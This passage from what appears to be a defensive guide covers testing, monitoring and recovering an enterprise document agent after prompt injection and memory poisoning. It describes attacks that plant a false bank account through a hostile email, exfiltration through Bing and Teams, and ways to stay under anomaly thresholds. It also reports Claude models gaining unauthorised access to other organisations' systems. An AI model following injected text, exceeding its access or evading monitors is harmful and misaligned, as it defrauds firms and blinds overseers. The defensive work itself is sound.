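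These rates overstate the danger to a typical company in some ways. Google had switched off the protections outside the model, and the attacking agents saw a score for every attempt, whereas someone emailing a firm may get no reply. A model might also refuse a plainly harmful action more often than a harmless one, although some leaks, such as emailing a renewal date to the wrong supplier, look harmless.

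Old attacks are a particularly poor test. The 95 successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues released with their competition software worked on the open-weight model Qwen, but none worked on any closed model. An agent built on a closed model would therefore pass that set even if it were vulnerable to other attacks. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, so a test set should use attacks that have succeeded against resistant models.

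The firm should give its testers full details of the safeguards and let them revise each attack after it fails. It should also set aside some tasks that nobody uses while developing attacks or adjusting defences. Otherwise, staff can tune a filter until it blocks 300 known emails while learning little about whether it would block a new one. CAISI developed its attacks on one set of office tasks and measured them on another, where the success rate was 81%, compared with 11% for the best existing attack.

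The test report should state how many attempts the testers made and in what share of scenarios they succeeded at least once. Contestants rarely succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, for example, but they broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. If testers get restricted data out even once, the firm should remove the outgoing channel or the access that made the theft possible, rather than just block the wording of that attack. It should then run the test again.

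### When to repeat the tests

A new model can react differently to the same text, so the organisation should repeat the hostile-text, memory and ordinary-work tests whenever the model changes, including when the vendor updates it under the same name. Google's researchers continuously run adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*.

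A new connector adds documents, people who can write to them and perhaps a way to send data out, so it requires the whole procedure. After a change to the memory system, the tester should repeat the multi-session tests, the access-removal test and the ordinary tasks that depend on memory. After a change to permission groups or to how the index copies them, the tester should repeat the planted-document and access-removal tests. The firm could automate these tests with little effort and run them every night.

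Some changes come without notice. For example, Bing's image search again became a way to get data out of Copilot after Microsoft's earlier fix. A short monthly test using the most damaging attacks, with some new wordings each time, could catch such a change even if the firm has altered nothing itself.

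## Detecting misuse and recovering from it

Testing can show that attacks on the contracts agent rarely succeed, but not that they never will. The firm also has to notice a successful attack, work out what happened and repair the damage. All three depend on what the agent's software recorded at the time.

### What to log

Suppose the finance department discovers that it has paid the haulage fee into the fraudster's account, using the number that the agent saved from an email three weeks earlier. To trace the payment back to the email, an investigator would need these records:

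| What to log | Record in this case |
|---|---|
| User or trigger | The contracts manager's request |
| Agent | The agent's own identity, with its software and model versions |
| Query | The search for the supplier's payment details |
| Documents returned | The identifier, version and source of each passage, including any the answer did not cite |
| Memory entries read | The entry holding the account number |
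| Memory entries written | The same entry three weeks earlier, with the email as its source, and any later note about the payment |
| Tool calls | The request to send an email, who approved it and whether it succeeded |
| Data sent | The recipient, text and attachments |

If the log leaves out memory, investigators can trace the incident back only as far as the manager's request, because the agent did not read the hostile email in that session.

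Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested how well different kinds of log help trace a fault to its origin. They planted faults in 120 runs of an agent, such as hostile text in a tool's result or a summary that dropped a user's restriction. Software worked backwards through the log to find the step where the fault began. It found the right step in 10.8% of runs with a standard tracing format, 16.7% with a log of tool calls alone, and 98.3% with full records of what entered and left the model's input and memory. When the full records lacked links between each piece of text and its source, the figure fell to 48.3%. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, so 98.3% is probably optimistic, but the drop to 48.3% is a good reason to log sources.

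Their records averaged 524 bytes because they held identifiers and hashes (short fingerprints computed from a text) instead of the text. One record for each of the agent's 5,000 daily passages would take about 2.6 megabytes a day. The firm has to keep the full text in its restricted store for as long as it keeps any memory entry made from that text. Microsoft keeps its audit logs of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, so a memory entry kept longer than that could outlast the record of its origin.

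Ordinary software should write the log, because a model may misreport what it read. The agent must not be able to edit the log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists the integrity of evidence among five dimensions of auditability. The firm can protect that integrity by including in each record a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old record breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole store could recompute the chain, so the firm should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system.

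Copilot's audit log records much of the information in the table. It includes the user, the agent and the files Copilot accessed, and flags any file in which Microsoft detected a prompt injection. Microsoft's list of common fields has none for memory, but according to its guidance on agent memory, Copilot sends memory events to Purview, Microsoft's compliance system. A reviewer can check whether these events are logged by saving a test memory and searching the log for it.

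Logs can also have accidental gaps. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes one, since fixed, that let users get Copilot to use a file without the audit record naming it. The article tests the fix by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it, and confirms that the log listed the file. An organisation can run the same test on any document agent in a few minutes.

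### An email sent in someone else's name

Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, staged an incident in which an agent used a man's account to send an email titled "Here is your invoice" to an executive at another company. These are the main records from 8 May 2026:

| Log | Time (UTC) | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Directory audit log | 15:06:23 | Matt's account gives consent for the agent to act on his behalf |
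| Sign-in log | 15:26:45 | "Agent001" receives a token for Matt's account, with permission to read and send mail |
| Mail log | 15:27:05 | Matt's account sends the email from an internet address belonging to Microsoft |
| Programming-interface log | 15:27:05 | The request to send the email comes from a different internet address |

The mail log lists Matt as both the user and the mailbox owner. An investigator who searched only by account would conclude that he sent the invoice himself. The agent appears in that log only as a long identifier in a separate field, and the investigator would need the sign-in log to find its name. The request also turned off the usual copy in Sent Items, so Matt would not have found the message there.

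Even together, these logs do not establish why the agent sent the email. Matt could have asked for it, or the agent could have followed instructions in a document. Only the agent's own log of queries, passages and memory entries could show which happened.

Agents' actions have become easier to find in Microsoft's logs. According to Microsoft's FAQ on agent identities, audit logs do not distinguish agents by default, and actions taken through an agent's own user account appear as user actions. Newer documentation describes an "agentType" field that identifies the agents involved in an event. The firm should check that its monitoring software imports that field.

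### Warning signs

The firm can detect some warning signs without statistics, because they break a rule it has set. If the contracts agent is not allowed to save anything in runs started by an incoming email, a memory entry from such a run is a fault. It is also a fault if the agent tries to open a salary review with a token for haulage documents. The document store will refuse the request, but repeated refusals suggest that hostile text is steering the agent or that someone has set the task limit too narrowly.

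Other signs depend on what is normal for the agent. For accounts that belong to software, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) looks for new outgoing destinations, new readers of a dataset and abnormal numbers of passages read. It measures abnormal volume with a z-score:

z = (today's count − average count) / standard deviation

Suppose the agent retrieves an average of 125 passages a day for each user, with a standard deviation of 40. If it retrieves 500 for one user in a day, that is about 9.4 standard deviations above the average and would stand out. An attacker who took only 40 extra passages a day would raise the count by one standard deviation and could collect 1,000 passages in 25 days without triggering an alarm.

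The range of files a session opens is harder to disguise than the amount of text it reads. Renewing a haulage contract should involve one supplier's files, so a session that opens contracts with 30 suppliers deserves attention even if it reads only one passage from each.

A first email to an address outside the supplier register is also worth checking. New web destinations are a less reliable sign, because EchoLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks sent data through Microsoft's own Teams and Bing services. The log should therefore keep the full web address of each request, including the part after the domain name, where any stolen text would appear.

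### Decoy documents

A decoy is a planted document that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it is suspicious. An agent can set off false alarms, because vector search returns whatever is closest to the question. A fake file called "Haulage bids 2027, final prices" would match ordinary questions about haulage costs, and the agent might give the manager an invented price. If the firm puts decoys among documents the agent may read, the search software should raise the alarm and withhold the text from the model.

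A simpler option is to put a decoy where the agent is not permitted to read, such as a fake pay review in a personnel folder. If the agent retrieves it, a permission check has failed. The firm can also plant a fake API key that triggers an alarm when anyone tries it, which could reveal a theft that the agent's own logs missed. The Salesloft Drift attacker searched stolen records for API keys. But no decoy would detect the false bank account, because the fraudster never has to read anything confidential.

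### Why systems that learn human behaviour misjudge agents

Many companies use software that learns how each employee normally behaves and reports unusual activity. Splunk's *User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA) For Enterprise Security* gives the example of an employee who usually opens 20 files a day and suddenly downloads 2,000 at 3 a.m. The contracts agent is designed to retrieve 5,000 passages a day and work at 3 a.m., so software that judged it by human standards would flag it for suspected data theft every day.

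The software could adapt to the agent's habits, but then an extra 2,000 passages would be only a 40% increase. If the agent has delegated access and the logs list its retrievals under the manager's name, the software would learn a pattern that combines her activity with the agent's. A thief who stole her password could then download hundreds of files without appearing unusual.

Coding agents already trigger security rules meant to catch intruders. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines records of this from customers' Windows computers. According to The Hacker News (2026), the records covered a week in June, and the suspicious actions included decrypting passwords saved in browsers and adding files to the startup folder. If a security team responded by exempting agents from those rules, an attacker who took control of an agent would be exempt too.

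In *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, Sharad warns that judging agents against baselines of human behaviour could produce many false alarms, while treating them as plain automation could miss real anomalies. A separate baseline for each agent and type of task partly avoids both problems. This baseline has to be rebuilt whenever the model or a connector changes, and if someone has already compromised the agent by then, the monitoring software will learn the hostile behaviour as normal.

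Misuse can occur without triggering many alerts. Intezer (2026), a security vendor, classed about 73,000 of 16.9 million alerts (0.43%) as related to AI, and that number rose every month. But it found that employees rarely trigger alerts on their computers when they connect outside AI applications or paste documents into them, although company data leaves the organisation this way.

### How many alarms are real

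PromptArmor, the best of the detectors that Dash and colleagues tested, caught 67.67% of memory attacks and flagged about 1% of harmless texts. Suppose the firm runs it on the contracts agent's 5,000 passages a day, and one of them is hostile:

false alarms = 4,999 × 0.01 ≈ 50

real alarms = 1 × 0.6767 ≈ 0.68

share of alarms that are real = 0.68 / (50 + 0.68) ≈ 1.3%

At one hostile passage a day, about one alarm in 75 is real. Checking the alarms at 10 minutes each would take more than eight hours a day, and on about one day in three the hostile passage would not trigger an alarm. That rate is a high estimate. At one hostile passage a month, only about one alarm in 2,200 would be real, and a reviewer would probably stop reading the alarms carefully long before the real one arrived.

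If one hostile passage arrives a day, the detector could flag no more than about one in 7,400 harmless passages for half its alarms to be real. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would require testing about 22,000 harmless passages with no false alarms.

A more practical approach is to alert a person only when a suspicious action follows the flagged passage, such as a memory write or an email to a new address. If one in 50 harmless flagged passages precedes such an action, false alarms fall from 50 a day to one. About 40% of alarms would then be real, provided that every attack the detector catches leads to such an action. An attack that only misstates a notice period to the manager would lead to no such action, so it would raise no alarm. Software can label the other flagged passages as untrusted without taking up anyone's time.

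A detector that looks for a memory recall followed by a second action will flag harmless work unless the second action is unusual for the agent. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) ran such a detector on 4,360 harmless sessions, and it flagged the agent whenever it recalled a memory and then sent an email. An agent does this when it looks up a deadline and emails it to its team. Only the recipient's address distinguished this from theft, and the detector did not use addresses.

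### Recovery in order

Once someone confirms that the agent has passed on a false account number, the firm should work through these steps:

1. Stop the agent, including its scheduled tasks and any that an incoming email can start.
2. Revoke its access tokens, refresh tokens and API keys, and any tokens that other software obtained by exchanging them.
3. Preserve the evidence by copying the logs, the memory, the index entries and the email.
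4. Find the first hostile source by working back from the payment to the memory entry and from there to the email.
5. Remove that source from the document store and the index, including forwarded copies and attachments that someone has saved.
6. Trace every memory entry derived from it.
7. Restore the memory, either by repairing it or by going back to an earlier copy.
8. Review what the agent has already done, including emails, changed records and answers that users relied on.
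9. Retest with the original attack and new wordings of it before restarting the agent.

Responders should deal with urgent harm immediately rather than leave it until the eighth step. For example, if a payment may still be in progress, someone should phone the finance department and the bank while a colleague stops the agent.

Deleting the email and resetting the manager's password would not be enough, as the CoSnitch attack on Copilot showed. The memory entry is a separate copy, and a password only controls who can sign in. Deleting the email first would also destroy the best evidence of where the entry came from.

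### Repairing the memory

The false number may also be in entries that the agent wrote or altered later. In the ordinary attacks that Yang and colleagues ran within one area of work, such entries contributed to 18% to 40% of later retrievals of hostile text, depending on the memory system. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that a repair covers only the derived material that somebody has found, so a repair based on an incomplete log will miss some of it.

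*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes a method for tracing the effects of a false memory entry. Software builds a graph of which entries and actions depended on which others, then follows it forward from the false entry. Before removing anything, it checks whether a trusted source independently supports the affected item. For example, a note that the haulage fee is due in March could stay if the signed agreement confirms it. The software then deletes or quarantines the bad entries and repeats only the affected work.

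Asking the agent to clean up its own memory is less reliable. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 24 combinations of agent software, model and memory system, using a general request that did not identify the false entry. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the false content in 86% of poisoned cases, but did so without losing any required legitimate memory in only 56%. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, this stricter success rate was 93% on the OpenClaw agent software but 24% on HERMES, so a firm can't predict the result from the model and memory system alone.

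Provenance gives an administrator a better starting point. *memorywire* reports a test of seven recovery procedures on a memory with 30 planted entries, scored from 0 to 1 on removing those entries, preventing their return and keeping useful ones. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while OWASP's content filter scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing. The author also built the benchmark, and 30 entries is a small test. For the contracts agent, deleting everything from outside sources would remove suppliers' genuine phone numbers, so the firm should delete only what came from the fraudster's email. If an otherwise sound entry contains a false statement, a person has to remove it, since no automatic procedure in the test could do so without losing the rest of the entry.

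Restoring an old copy of the whole memory is quicker, but the copy must predate the hostile email. If three weeks have passed and each of the 40 users has approved three entries per working day, the firm loses about 1,800 entries. The old copy also brings back anything users have since deleted or corrected, such as a former contact's personal details or an out-of-date notice period. The firm has to repeat those changes before restarting the agent. It can then re-add later entries whose sources it trusts. An old copy is the better choice when the log is too incomplete to trace the false entries.

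Restoring the agent's memory does not undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or making a payment. It may also leave behind temporary working data, which the server that runs the model can keep between steps. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which such data from cancelled work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the cancelled text was no longer in the model's input. Rebuilding the data fixed every case, so the firm should close all old sessions and restart the agent in new ones.

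### How long detection and recovery take

There is little public evidence on detecting misuse of these agents and recovering from it. In the Salesloft Drift theft, Cloudflare learned of the problem 11 days after the attacker's first login. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, one of which went undetected for months. None of these cases involved a document agent with a poisoned memory.

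Research on recovery is limited. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed offered any way to roll an agent back, and that none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. Chen and colleagues have since measured how often recovery succeeds in the laboratory. Microsoft advises organisations to track their average time to detect and repair memory corruption, but gives no typical figure for comparison.

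The firm can run an exercise to measure how long it takes to detect misuse and recover from it. Without warning the people on duty, a tester emails the shared inbox a harmless false fact containing a unique marker and confirms that the agent has saved it. If the agent refuses to save it, the tester can plant the entry directly in its memory. The tester then records when someone notices, when the agent stops, when its last access token stops working and when the marker has gone from every memory entry and index. At its usual rate, the agent makes about 200 more retrievals each hour it keeps running. At least one exercise should start at night, when the agent is still running but most of the people who could stop it are off duty.
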